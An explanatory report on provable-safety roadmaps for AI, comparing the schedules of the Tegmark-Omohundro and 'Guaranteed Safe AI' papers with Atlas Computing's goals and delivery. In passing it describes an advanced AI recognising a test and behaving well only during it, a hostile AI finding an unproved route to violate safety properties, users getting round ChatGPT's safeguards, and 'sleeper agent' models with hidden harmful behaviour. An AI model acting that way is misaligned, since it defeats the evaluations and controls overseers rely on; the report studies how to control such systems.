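# Provable-safety roadmaps outside ARIA: their schedules and the AI capabilities they wait for

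## What it means to prove that an AI system is safe

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for every input that the model of the system allows. The field took shape in the 1980s, and by 2000 engineers routinely used automatic provers to check chip designs and critical software. Several groups now propose to hold advanced AI to the same standard. Under their plans, a powerful system would act only after a machine had checked a proof that the system, or the action it recommends, obeys rules written by people.

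Most of the argument comes from two papers. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argued that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto. Eight months later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combined that proposal and several related ones into one framework. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and formal-methods specialists such as Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley and Clark Barrett of Stanford. Tegmark and Omohundro are also among them, so its agreement with the first paper is not independent support.

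David "davidad" Dalrymple, joint lead author of the 2024 paper, was then working at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research. He directed ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme until Nora Ammann took over in 2026. The programme pays teams to build open-source tools that AI agents can use to model and verify critical systems.

Three nonprofits work on related plans. Atlas Computing, which Evan Miyazono runs, formed in October 2023 to build tools for writing specifications and checking AI output against them. It had received no ARIA money when it announced itself, but outsiders easily mistake it for part of ARIA's programme because Miyazono and Dalrymple had worked together at the technology company Protocol Labs and Atlas set out to build an ecosystem around Safeguarded AI. The Beneficial AI Foundation works with Tegmark on using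 AI to speed up formal verification. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, develops technical approaches to AI safety from research that he leads, Fortune (2026) reported.

### A small program and its proof

Take a program that receives two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the larger one. Its specification is the requirement written in a formal language, precise enough for a machine to check. If r stands for the result, three clauses are enough:

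- r ≥ a
- r ≥ b
- r = a or r = b

The third clause is easy to forget. Without it, a program that returned |a| + |b|, which is 5 for the inputs 2 and 3, would also meet the specification, since that sum is never smaller than either number.

The one-line program returns a if a ≥ b and otherwise returns b. The proof has two cases. If a ≥ b, the program returns a, so r = a. The first clause becomes a ≥ a, which is always true, the second becomes a ≥ b, which is the assumption, and the third holds because r = a. If b > a, the program returns b, so r = b. The first clause becomes b ≥ a, which follows from b > a, the second becomes b ≥ b, which is always true, and the third holds because r = b. Every pair of whole numbers falls into one of these cases, so the program is correct for all of them. Testing every pair of 64-bit numbers instead, at a billion pairs a second, would take about 10²² years.

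A proof checker is a small, trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Someone first has to write the argument as a list of formal statements. The checker confirms that each line is an axiom, an assumption in force at that point, or the result of applying a permitted rule to earlier lines. Then it compares the conclusion with the specification. If the author had mistakenly used a ≥ b in the second case, the checker would reject the proof because nothing would justify that line. But it would accept a correct proof that |a| + |b| satisfies the first two clauses, even if the programmer wanted something else, because it checks the conclusion only against the specification.

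People seldom write such lists by hand. They use a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, in which people or AI write proofs and a checker tests them. Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, automates more of this process. The programmer attaches the three clauses to the function as postconditions, and Dafny searches for the proof. For a function this small, it can find the proof without help. For harder programs, as Tegmark and Omohundro point out, users have to supply hints such as loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats.

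### Why finding a proof is hard and checking one is cheap

A computer represents a proof as a string of symbols. Even with an alphabet of only two symbols, there are 2ⁿ strings of length n, and hardly any of them prove the statement in question. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore treat verification as a search problem, broadly like finding a good move in Go. They say the main way to shrink the search is to split a proof of length 2n into two halves and find each separately. This cuts the number of candidates from 2²ⁿ to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ, or from about 10³⁰ to about 2 × 10¹⁵ when n = 50. The saving depends on choosing a good halfway statement. Mathematicians do this by intuition, and Tegmark and Omohundro hoped language models would learn to do it.

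Checking a proof needs no search. Their example is a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics. It consists of about 300 lines of Python, takes time proportional to the length of the proof, and can check any proof in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The program can be so short because Metamath proofs leave nothing for it to work out. According to Metamath's site, each proof spells out every step, and each step only applies an axiom or an earlier result by substituting expressions for variables. Checking can also be fast. *Metamath-knife*, a checker written in Rust, checks more than 28,000 proofs in less than a second, according to its developers.

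A checker can have bugs, so Metamath's maintainers routinely run five checkers, written by different people in five programming languages, over their main library. A false proof would have to get past all five. That is good protection for mathematics, but for software the 300 lines are only part of what people have to trust. A proof about a program also needs a formal account of what each instruction in the programming language does, and a compiler and processor that behave accordingly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

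The idea is attractive for AI because checking a proof is easier than finding one. The result of the check doesn't depend on where the proof came from, so the proof can come from a person, a company with something to hide or a hostile machine. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write both the code and the proof, but never the checker. People would have to understand the checker and the specification, but not the proof, which might be far too long for anyone to read. Researchers in the field already work on this basis. In *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, Lummis (2026) announced a talk on measuring how well language models verify software, and observed that machines can check such proofs "despite their untrusted origin".

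A hostile author can still exploit a bad specification. If an AI supplied |a| + |b| against the two-clause version, the checker would accept it. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, therefore expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, and will have to audit both with great care.

### From a program to an AI system

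The specification of the small program concerned only its inputs and its output. Rules for AI usually concern what happens afterwards. Whether a DNA sequence is dangerous depends on what the molecule does in a human body, and nothing in the string of letters settles that without some biology. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add a further component to the specification and its verification. In their definition, guaranteed safe AI is AI with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three things:

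- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a specification, which states in terms of that model which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which establishes how far the system meets the specification, given the world model.

One of their examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins, and to accept useful ones. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each sequence, the verifier has to show that the risk stays below a conservative limit. Almost all the difficulty is in the biology rather than in writing down the limit.

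Instead of a full proof, the verifier may provide a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that converges on the correct value as computing time grows. If every output must pass the verifier before it takes effect, the verifier does not need to examine the AI's internal workings, and the guarantee applies to each output separately.

Today's developers rely mainly on testing, including red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Tests find faults but cannot show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. Testing can also be used to estimate failure rates. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles.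 That is optimistic, because the usual 95 per cent upper bound from such a record is about three in a million. The estimate also stops being valid once conditions change, for instance if other motorists start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars. An advanced AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

World models also rest on assumptions, as the 2024 paper acknowledges. It argues that a world model makes those assumptions explicit, so a regulator can dispute them. This is an advantage over testing, but it yields safety only if someone can estimate how wrong the model might be. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the paper says, then a policy that provably satisfies the specification over n steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an equally sound proof over a thousand steps, this lower bound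 is about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further, arguing that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a violation somewhere, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI may well find it. They infer this from the fact that computers have finitely many states and from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. The inference is sound for a system that the axioms describe completely. But it puts no limit on the length of the proof, so even if a system is provably safe, people may not find the proof in time to use it.

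Their design also depends on proof-carrying code and provably compliant hardware. Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s, is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification, so the recipient can check the proof before running the software. Provably compliant hardware extends the idea to devices. Makers would prove, for example, that a lock opens only for the right key, or that a graphics processor will not run code without a valid proof.

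The leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers adjusted by training and contain no human-readable program. Tegmark and Omohundro consider them too messy to verify. They propose using networks to discover algorithms and knowledge, having AI rewrite the results as ordinary code with proofs, and deploying only the code. The Beneficial AI Foundation has adopted this as its core idea. Dalrymple and colleagues list it as a complementary approach, since their framework allows a network to remain in use as long as the verifier can certify its behavior.

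Between them, the plans need five pieces of work:

1. Code with proofs. AI has to write software together with a proof that it meets a given specification. Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, calls this vericoding when people write only the specification and AI does the rest.
2. Specifications. Someone has to put the rules into formal language, from "nobody gets in without valid credentials", which is fairly easy, to "do not harm people", which nobody yet knows how to write.
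3. World models. Any rule about effects outside the computer needs a description of those effects that is accurate enough to reason from, with honest limits on its error.
4. Verified replacements for neural networks. AI has to extract what a trained network has learned and turn it into code that a prover can handle, without losing the abilities that made the network useful.
5. Proof-checking hardware. Manufacturers have to design, build and sell chips and other devices that run nothing without a valid proof, and governments or industry bodies have to make such devices the standard.

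## Reading a schedule out of the two research papers

Neither paper gives a date for completing its plan. Both still contain a good deal about timing, and sorting those statements into five kinds makes it possible to recover a rough schedule:

- calendar dates, such as a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2027;
- vague nearness, in words such as "soon";
- capability thresholds, which tie a step to what AI can do at the time;
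- order of work, which puts some steps or targets before others;
- conditions on effort, which make progress depend on money, people or regulation.

Only a calendar date can be entered directly in a timetable. A capability threshold can be turned into a date once someone forecasts when AI will reach it. An order of work shows which steps have to wait for others, but not for how long. A forecast that depends on a certain level of effort is hard to test, because if the effort is never made, missing the date doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

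### A deadline taken from AGI forecasts

The only future dates in Tegmark and Omohundro's paper are other people's forecasts of AGI. The median forecast on Metaculus, a site where users predict events, had fallen within a few years from many decades away to 2027 for "weakly general" AI and 2032 for a general AI system. Forecasters expected superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, a few years after that. The plan is meant to have controls in place before AGI can attack anything, so the AGI dates serve as its deadline. In September 2023, that deadline was roughly four or nine years away, depending on the definition of AGI.

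The median forecast is a lenient deadline because the forecasters estimated that AGI was as likely to come before it as after. A plan that finished in the median year would have about an even chance of being too late.

Tegmark and Omohundro give no date for the plan itself, saying in the abstract only that the approach will "soon be technically feasible". In the body, they use "soon" for AI that proves properties of programs, fully automatic verification of code, and the training data for theorem proving. They do not use it for proof-checking hardware, and they admit that some components of the plan do not exist yet. Their case for "soon" therefore mostly concerns code with proofs, one of the plan's five pieces of work.

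The evidence for it is a trend in mathematics. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-f, a language model trained to write proofs, proved 56.5 per cent of Metamath's theorems. In 2022 a group at Meta reached 82.6 per cent with a method called HyperTree Proof Search. The unproved share fell from 43.5 to 17.4 per cent, a factor of 2.5 in two years. At the same rate it would have fallen to about 7 per cent in 2024 and below 3 per cent in 2026. Tegmark and Omohundro do not make this calculation, and two results from different groups are a weak basis for it. Metamath's theorems are also pieces of mathematics that people had already stated and proved, whereas the plan needs proofs about large programs. No comparable trend was available for programs. The paper lists a large database of verified programs, with their specifications and proofs, among the things researchers still had to build.

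Tegmark and Omohundro also suspected that theorem proving in 2023 was at the stage several other AI fields had reached around 2014, just before machine learning transformed them. The timeline this implies depends on the field. A program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, two years after 2014, and GPT-4, the paper's own example of surprising progress, appeared nine years after, in 2023. Counting from 2023, theorem proving would succeed in 2025 if it followed Go and in 2032 if it followed language models. The comparison is thus compatible with success well before AGI or in the same year as the later AGI forecast.

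They answer the objection that full automation of programming and verification will take decades by pointing out that, only a few years earlier, most AI researchers had expected GPT-4's abilities to take decades too, so nobody should dismiss an imminent breakthrough as impossible. This is a fair reason to distrust long forecasts, but it does not support any particular short one.

One capability threshold in the paper threatens the whole schedule. If the safe system is to be ordinary code, someone has to extract the knowledge from the neural network that learned it. The network might write out its own knowledge, as a physicist writes down the law of falling objects. But humans are the only species that does this fairly well, and Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI would have to reach AGI level to do it. The method would then become available only after AGI, which it was supposed to prepare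 for. Their alternative is to have a separate AI, with full access to the network, do mechanistic interpretability, which means working out which algorithms a trained network uses by studying its internal parts. They name no capability threshold for that, and in 2023 people still did most of this work by hand.

The path has three steps: AI discovers algorithms and knowledge, AI turns them into proof-carrying code, and the world adopts a standard for hardware and operating systems that run only such code. A separate order of priority puts nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, followed by the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AGI, the factories that make them and the supply chains behind the factories. Early success with the GPUs would postpone the deadline for everything else, because whoever controls them can also slow frontier AI. However, the hardware standard is the last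 of the three steps and the one that needs worldwide agreement.

Tegmark and Omohundro call the level of safety research in 2023 "paltry", citing an estimate that it received less than $150 million. They ask whether human survival might be worth spending $1 trillion, or even $50 trillion, out of a world economy of $105 trillion. They also want governments to make developers prove that AI is safe before deployment, as they do with drugs, which would hold AGI back until the proofs were ready. In October 2023 the blogger behind Bayesian Investor reviewed the paper in a post titled *Provably Safe AI*, and guessed that if insurers demanded safety proofs for advanced GPUs, AI progress would pause for one to ten years. He did not know whether the pause would end because the proofs succeeded or because enforcement failed.

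### Safety levels in place of dates

Dalrymple and colleagues give no calendar dates for AGI or for their own plan. They use the AI Safety Levels (ASL) that Anthropic introduced in 2023 to grade how dangerous a model is. ASL-1 models pose no meaningful catastrophic risk. ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving instructions for biological weapons, but add little to what a search engine or textbook offers. Many language models of 2024 appeared to be at this level. ASL-3 models substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some low-level autonomy. ASL-4 and higher levels, which Anthropic had not yet defined in the same detail, refer to human-level and superhuman intelligence.

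Dalrymple and colleagues would use an ASL-3 system to index the mathematical literature, the first stage in building their prover. They hope to train that prover to nearly the standard of a human expert without giving it ASL-4 capabilities. They also expect guarantees that rest on a world model to become increasingly critical from ASL-3 onwards. So the main work can start when ASL-3 systems exist, and it should be finished before ASL-4 systems do. Faster progress in AI brings both dates forward. Whether the plan fits depends on the time between them, which the paper does not estimate.

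They think a strong prover could stay below ASL-4 because its world would be so small. It would read only mathematics and computer science, and its only action would be to add proved facts to a library. The proposal for training it centres on autoformalisation, the translation of informal mathematics into a formal language by machine:

1. An ASL-3 system indexes the existing literature, formal and informal, so that other models can search it.
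2. Language models extract statements and definitions from the texts and formalise them. Early training data come from human-checked translations and from cycle-consistency training, which rewards a model when its translation survives the trip into the formal language and back.
3. A second model learns to write proofs from the existing stock of formal theorems.
4. The two models then improve together. Whenever the prover proves a translated statement, and the statement is as useful for proving other things as its informal original, the system counts the translation as correct and trains on it. The prover trains on its own successful proofs.

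Christian Szegedy, one of the seventeen authors, proposed this loop in 2020. By 2024 several of its parts existed as proofs of concept, and Dalrymple and colleagues concluded that a full solution might be realisable "in the coming years". They cautioned that the translation models had to improve before the loop could start. The test in the fourth step is also indirect, because a mistranslated statement can be both provable and useful. Their estimate covers only the prover, and they give no similar one for world models or specifications. They grade possible versions of each on a numbered scale according to how much safety a version would give, not when it might exist.

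Their eight examples show a similar spread. The closest to being achieved is translating code from one programming language into another, such as from C to Rust, with a proof that the new program does the same as the old. Researchers had already solved simple cases. The furthest off is a "climate agent" that proposes geoengineering schemes and verifies that they will stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems, which would take a trustworthy model of the entire climate system. The examples between them include self-driving cars, household robots, medical diagnosis and DNA screening. Dalrymple and colleagues say the examples range from applications tractable now or soon to ones that nobody has realised, but the list is not a sequence of milestones. Household robots come third and the verified rewriting of existing software sixth, although the software is surely easier to specify.

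They write that significant progress could be made on the core problems "with a concerted research effort". Joar Skalse, the paper's other lead author, went further when he announced it online. He wrote that, with a sufficient push, the strategy could plausibly be implemented on a "moderately short time scale", and that it should not need any fundamentally new insights, since better versions of existing techniques might be enough. He did not say how large a push or how much time it would take. The claim about insights is at least testable, but it is bold for a plan that includes models of human physiology and the climate.

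| Kind of statement | Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023 | Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar dates | AGI in 2027 or 2032, from Metaculus; no date for the plan | None |
| Vague nearness | "Soon", for the approach as a whole and for AI that proves code correct | Autoformalisation loop perhaps "in the coming years"; quick partial successes plausible |
| Capability thresholds | AI that verifies code without human help; possibly AGI, if a system has to explain its own knowledge | ASL-3 to index the literature; near-expert prover below ASL-4 |
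| Order of work | Discover algorithms, write proved code, standardise hardware; protect weapons and biolabs first, then GPUs, factories and supply chains | No fixed sequence; cheap tests and ambitious guarantees side by side |
| Conditions on effort | Far more money than in 2023; a global hardware standard, backed by law | A "concerted research effort" |

Neither paper estimates how long any step takes, so readers can't count back from 2027, or from ASL-4, to the date by which work on chips or world models would have to begin.

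### What it costs to be late

A late plan can still be worth having if its finished parts are useful without the rest. The two papers differ on this, largely because Tegmark and Omohundro consider proof the only path. Spelled out, their argument from Gödel's completeness theorem runs as follows:

1. Take a set of axioms that describes a system completely, and a safety property, for instance that the system never runs a certain program without a valid key.
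2. If no proof of the property from the axioms exists, then by the theorem the property is false in at least one structure that satisfies them.
3. A computer has finitely many states, so axioms can pin down its behaviour exactly. The structure in which the property fails is then the computer itself, and there must be some way to make it violate the property.
4. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way, and a hostile one will use it.

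They conclude that humanity needs infrastructure that can be proven safe, and needs to have the proof in hand, because an adversary can manipulate any weaker kind of evidence.

The first three steps determine whether a proof exists, but not how long it is. A finite machine always has a crude proof that checks every state in turn. A single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so nobody could write that proof down. Much shorter proofs often exist, because good programmers build software from parts that work for simple reasons, but the theorem does not guarantee one.

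This means that a failed search for a proof does not by itself show that a system is dangerous. The Bayesian Investor reviewer accepted that inference only if the search is practically unlimited and the property is exactly the one people need. A missing proof of a property stricter than people need does not show that the system is dangerous, and proving a property that is too weak does not make them safe.

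Tegmark and Omohundro's partial answer is to deploy only code that comes with a proof. If a proof hasn't been found, people go without a useful system but stay safe, as long as everyone accepts that loss. When Omohundro defended the same rule in an online discussion in 2024, a commenter replied that applying it to every potentially dangerous use would be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even with massive effort on verification. If so, developers under commercial pressure would have a reason to run unproved systems while they waited for proofs.

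The argument also covers only the system that the axioms describe. Omohundro's own example in that discussion was Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A proof that treats memory as perfect storage does not rule out this attack. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, makes the point more generally. Its page *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* answers no, because a proof may not govern what an AI really does if people are wrong about how the world works. Tegmark and Omohundro would model devices down to the physics and bound the error. But they list the framework for doing so among their unsolved challenge problems, so the argument depends on work that had not yet seriously begun.

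They also word their conclusion in two ways. In the abstract, they call proof the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI, but later they call it "likely" the only way to avoid existential risk. The first claim is nearly true by definition, since they count only a proof as a guarantee. The second is a forecast about every other safety method, and Gödel's theorem cannot support it.

If the stronger claim were true, a plan that was nearly complete when AGI arrived would still fail at its main purpose, because an AGI that could not run on proof-checking chips could run on other chips. Tegmark and Omohundro quote a lock-picker's remark that security is only as good as its weakest link. But they expect useful results along the way, such as computers that provably keep intruders out, which would help even if no one formalised "don't harm humans".

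Because nobody knows when AI will cross each safety level, Dalrymple and colleagues call for an "anytime" portfolio of research. The term comes from computing, where an anytime algorithm can be stopped at any moment and still return a usable answer, which improves the longer it runs. The portfolio would include methods that take less work, such as red-teaming, as well as full guarantees, so that whenever a dangerous system appeared, people could use the best protection available by then. They argue that secure software, remote kill switches, verified sensors and chips that work only in permitted places may all be feasible even if the most ambitious proposals are not. They also concede that their framework may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote this paper, although their own paper has "the only path" in its title.

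The 2024 paper replaces the weakest-link model with "defence in depth", which means stacking several imperfect protections. Which model applies depends on the attacker. Several layers help against accidents, ordinary criminals and AI systems of limited ability, because each layer stops some of them. An adversary that can search every route at once may need only one unproved route to succeed. Partial results are therefore most useful before superintelligence exists and may help little afterwards.

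### What the authors forecast afterwards

In later talks, posts and comments, the authors became more specific about proofs, but their remarks on rules and hardware suggested longer delays. In the discussion under the review *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro wrote that deciding which actions to guard against, and by what rules, should be one of humanity's main activities "for the next decade". Counted from 2023, that decade ends in 2033, after both of the median AGI dates that his paper cites. He still left room for an earlier start. He thought coarse rules would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that the first version could consist of existing human rules, such as those for biohazard laboratories, written so that machines can check them.

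In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark predicted that AI would revolutionise formal verification, but again gave no date. He also proposed making AGI without quantitative safety bounds illegal. Under such a law, late progress in formal verification would delay AGI rather than defeat the plan.

The clearest dates are in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a July 2024 discussion of the plan's prospects by Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the 2024 paper. They took their deadline from *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected human-level AI by 2027 and superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029. They reported that many researchers in the field thought AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years, around mid-2026. They suggested that by then an AI tool might produce in an afternoon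 a verified control system that would otherwise take a software team a year.

They concluded from this that people should spend the two years preparing for the future tools, by creating libraries of specifications and formal models of engineering, and put less effort into building systems with the tools of 2024. This makes sense if the forecast is right, but if the tools come late, most of the building will be delayed too.

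The post also describes a hopeful version of 2025, which Goldhaber and Omohundro called a potential scenario and not a forecast. In it, developers adapt Meta's Llama 4 model to generate verified software and hardware, the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear, and chipmakers change GPUs so that they run only constrained models. The vulnerabilities remained at the end of 2025, but the scenario shows how quickly Goldhaber and Omohundro thought the later steps might follow once AI could do the proving.

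A commenter on the post thought the work would take at least five to ten years of effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI to help. Counting from August 2024, that means 2029 to 2034. Omohundro answered that AI would do most of the work. The commenter accepted this but said the bottleneck was changing how people work and replacing physical infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that the human response was the great unknown, and suspected that the big shifts would not come until AI had caused disasters, which would make part of the schedule depend on when those disasters happen. The post cites a prediction market that gave a 29 per cent chance of an AI "warning shot" before 20 October 2026.

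The only bet is about a hardware project from the post, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an invitation to co-author the 2024 paper, offered to bet against the lock, and one of the paper's co-authors, apparently Goldhaber, staked $1,000 against his $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if a formally verified design and at least three working copies don't both exist by the end of 2026. If they do, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick the lock.

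At those stakes the co-author needed only a one-in-eleven chance, about 9 per cent, to break even. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10 per cent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede, since he was still unsure how much AI alone might speed things up. No technical failure had lowered his estimate, but work had not begun even on a lock, which is far simpler than a GPU.

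## What Atlas Computing and similar nonprofits planned and delivered

Atlas Computing set itself tasks with dates, unlike Tegmark, Omohundro, Dalrymple and their co-authors. Its head, Evan Miyazono, wrote to supporters every few months from February 2024, so readers can compare his early plans with his later reports.

When Atlas Computing announced itself in April 2024, it had no office and two staff, Miyazono and the software lead Daniel Windham. It had raised nearly $1 million, mostly from Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker concerned with humanity's long-term survival.

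Atlas wanted to change how people check AI output. Usually a person asks a model for something and reviews the answer by hand, if at all. In Atlas's design, the person first writes a specification of baseline safety requirements and examines it with tools that don't use machine learning. A separate AI system proposes solutions with evidence that they meet the specification, and software checks the evidence automatically. Atlas compared this with Constitutional AI, in which people write principles so open to interpretation that a language model has to apply them. Atlas wanted at least a minimum set of rules that an ordinary program could enforce.

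### A forecast of years, not decades

The main forecast, in Atlas Computing's two-page paper for policymakers, *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, is that AI could bring formal verification into widespread use "in years not decades". Counted from 2024, that could mean almost any date before the mid-2040s, so nobody can yet call the forecast wrong.

Atlas argued that the extra cost of formal verification might disappear if AI did most of the work. Engineers had used formal verification only on the simplest or most critical parts of a system because it was too expensive elsewhere. In one project, verified code cost roughly twice as much as comparable unverified code. The results were good where people did pay for verification. For example, the American defence research agency DARPA funded an autonomous aircraft with verified software, which stayed secure while a team of attackers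 with physical access tried to break in.

Atlas also had a reason to hurry that did not depend on AGI. Code-writing models might learn to patch and exploit vulnerabilities at about the same time, which would favor attackers because patches take time to reach every machine. Atlas's deadline is therefore earlier than Tegmark and Omohundro's, since a model can be good at breaking into computers long before it is AGI.

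The paper lists four kinds of AI tool that Atlas wanted someone to build:

- tools that write specifications from ordinary language;
- tools that help people understand, compare and improve specifications, and find the cases they overlook;
- tools that write programs from specifications with little or no human input;
- tools that supply proofs, or other objective evidence, that the programs meet the specifications.

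Success would mean many more funders, trained practitioners and start-ups, and very broad use of the tools. Even complete success would leave most of the larger plan undone, because it would produce code proved correct and better ways to write specifications for it, but no model of how an AI system affects people or the climate, no replacement for neural networks and no proof-checking chips. Atlas planned for this, arguing that its tools would help people review AI output even if it made only partial progress.

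Atlas also expected to build them without any results from ARIA. Dalrymple's programme would use systems such as the British electricity grid to answer basic questions about specifications and models. Atlas would build prototypes, make them usable and find the first customers. It reasoned that government departments would adopt the full version faster if they were already using a simple one when ARIA finished.

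ARIA itself later decided that it needed less specialised AI research than planned. It had meant to give one team an eight-figure sum to set up an organisation that would train AI to use the programme's tools. The newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reported that ARIA cancelled the award in 2025 because it expected frontier models to acquire those skills anyway. The newsletter broadly agreed, but expressed surprise that ARIA had not foreseen this when it drew up the plan. The decision supports Atlas's assumption that a small nonprofit could leave improving AI to others.

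### The goals for 2024

Miyazono (2024), in *Atlas Computing updates*, set out four top goals for the year in February:

- organise a 200-person conference on AI with provable safety properties;
- persuade at least one government official to expand the supply of researchers who combine AI and formal verification;
- persuade the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, to add provable safety to the approaches it considers;
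- find funding and a leader for a competition in forecasting toxicity.

He did not report reaching any of them that year. Atlas came closest with the conference. It helped run a small workshop in Berkeley in December on using AI to scale up proofs. By April 2025 it had also held a Guaranteed Safe AI Summit for about 40 people from research, industry and philanthropy (Miyazono, 2025, *Atlas Computing updates*). It postponed a workshop planned for May, hoping to organise something bigger, and that autumn it held FMxAI 2025, a conference on formal methods and AI.

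The conference came a year late. Miyazono (2025), in the November edition of *Atlas Computing updates*, reported that 70 per cent of survey respondents would come again and would highly recommend it to colleagues. He gave no attendance figure, so the conference may or may not have reached 200 people. Atlas planned another for June 2026. Its accounts page on Open Collective, *Atlas Computing*, lists a fund for reimbursing that event's costs.

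By February 2024 Miyazono had found people at the National Security Agency, DARPA and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security who supported using AI to scale up formal verification. He concluded from talking to them that the main limit was a shortage of trained people. Atlas began talking to two groups that popularise mathematics about how to attract more, but Miyazono never reported that an official had agreed to expand training.

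He had made less progress with NIST, and in February he was still asking supporters to introduce him to its AI staff. In July, Windham was due to take part in a NIST meeting, according to *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2024), but NIST does not appear in the five later updates. The policy proposal Miyazono eventually published, in August 2025, was about a different problem. The Institute for Progress' *Evan Miyazono* page describes it as a plan for the Defense Department to lead teams that attack and defend AI models, to prevent "sleeper agents", models with hidden harmful behaviour.

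The toxicity competition mattered most for the larger plan. Atlas modelled it on CASP, a long-running contest in which research groups predict the shapes of proteins and organisers compare the predictions with laboratory results. Entrants would predict how toxic a substance is. Atlas hoped a list of measurable biological effects could then serve as a specification language for biochemistry. Someone could use it to specify, for example, that a new molecule must not damage the liver beyond a given level. This would have shown that people can write useful, objective specifications for a physical system as well as for software.

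Miyazono made the competition a goal for the year, but in the same message he described it as "pretty much on the back burner" for another month or two. In *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2024) wrote in April that he expected to speak about it at a biotechnology conference in May. The six updates from July 2024 to November 2025 do not mention it, so they give no sign that it found a leader or a funder. The competition was the only one of Atlas's first projects that dealt with effects outside a computer.

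Atlas would have missed these goals even with better AI, because they needed officials to change their priorities, donors to pay and someone to take charge. Atlas had two employees when it set the goals.

### The roadmap and the specification tool

Atlas made more progress on its technical work. In April 2024 Miyazono was finalising a contract with the Topos Institute, a mathematics research organisation, for a roadmap for making formal methods much easier and cheaper. He promised a list of "shovel-ready" projects for May. Shaowei Lin of Topos presented the work in a talk in May, and Atlas quietly released the report in July, about two months late.

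In *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*, Lin (2024) argued that formal verification is the best protection against attacks on the systems society relies on, and that AI can make it cheap enough for wide use. The roadmap describes concrete projects towards that end. Lin planned to demonstrate what language models could already do without special training. He also argued for "correct-by-construction" synthesis, in which a program is built in steps that each preserve its correctness. Language models normally produce code one fragment at a time, and someone has to find the errors afterwards.

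Neither Lin's summary nor Miyazono's updates give dates for the projects or specify how capable AI must be for each. Atlas wrote a separate document of milestones for experts and policy advisers. Miyazono described these as indicators that would "unlock more interest" in using AI for formal verification, so they mark growing support rather than stages in building safe AI.

In October, Miyazono (2024) wrote in *Atlas Computing* that Atlas's first prototype, a tool called InterAgent, would test whether ordinary software developers could easily write and debug formal specifications with AI's help. It would begin with Aeneas, a program that translates Rust code into languages such as Lean. By then Atlas had four staff, including a product lead hired to make sure the tools solved real users' problems. Miyazono did not report in later updates whether developers found the specifications easy to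 write and debug.

The work instead continued under a grant from Schmidt Sciences for an AI tool to generate, review and validate formal specifications for computer code, according to the funder's *Evan Miyazono* page. Atlas's accounts show $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences since February 2025. Atlas planned to start by turning written descriptions of how cryptography should work into formal ones, and hoped to try the same method on other kinds of policy. Miyazono (2025) wrote in *Atlas Computing updates* in March that Atlas had hired Jason Gross for the ten months of the grant.

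By mid-April Gross had left, with Atlas's support, to pursue more ambitious work on autoformalisation. Alexandre Rademaker joined part-time to help with the specification tool, and Lin returned briefly, also part-time. The Beneficial AI Foundation agreed to share the work. Atlas would help people write specifications and check that they were the right ones, and the foundation would prove that code met them. Miyazono did not announce a finished tool in his updates of August and November 2025.

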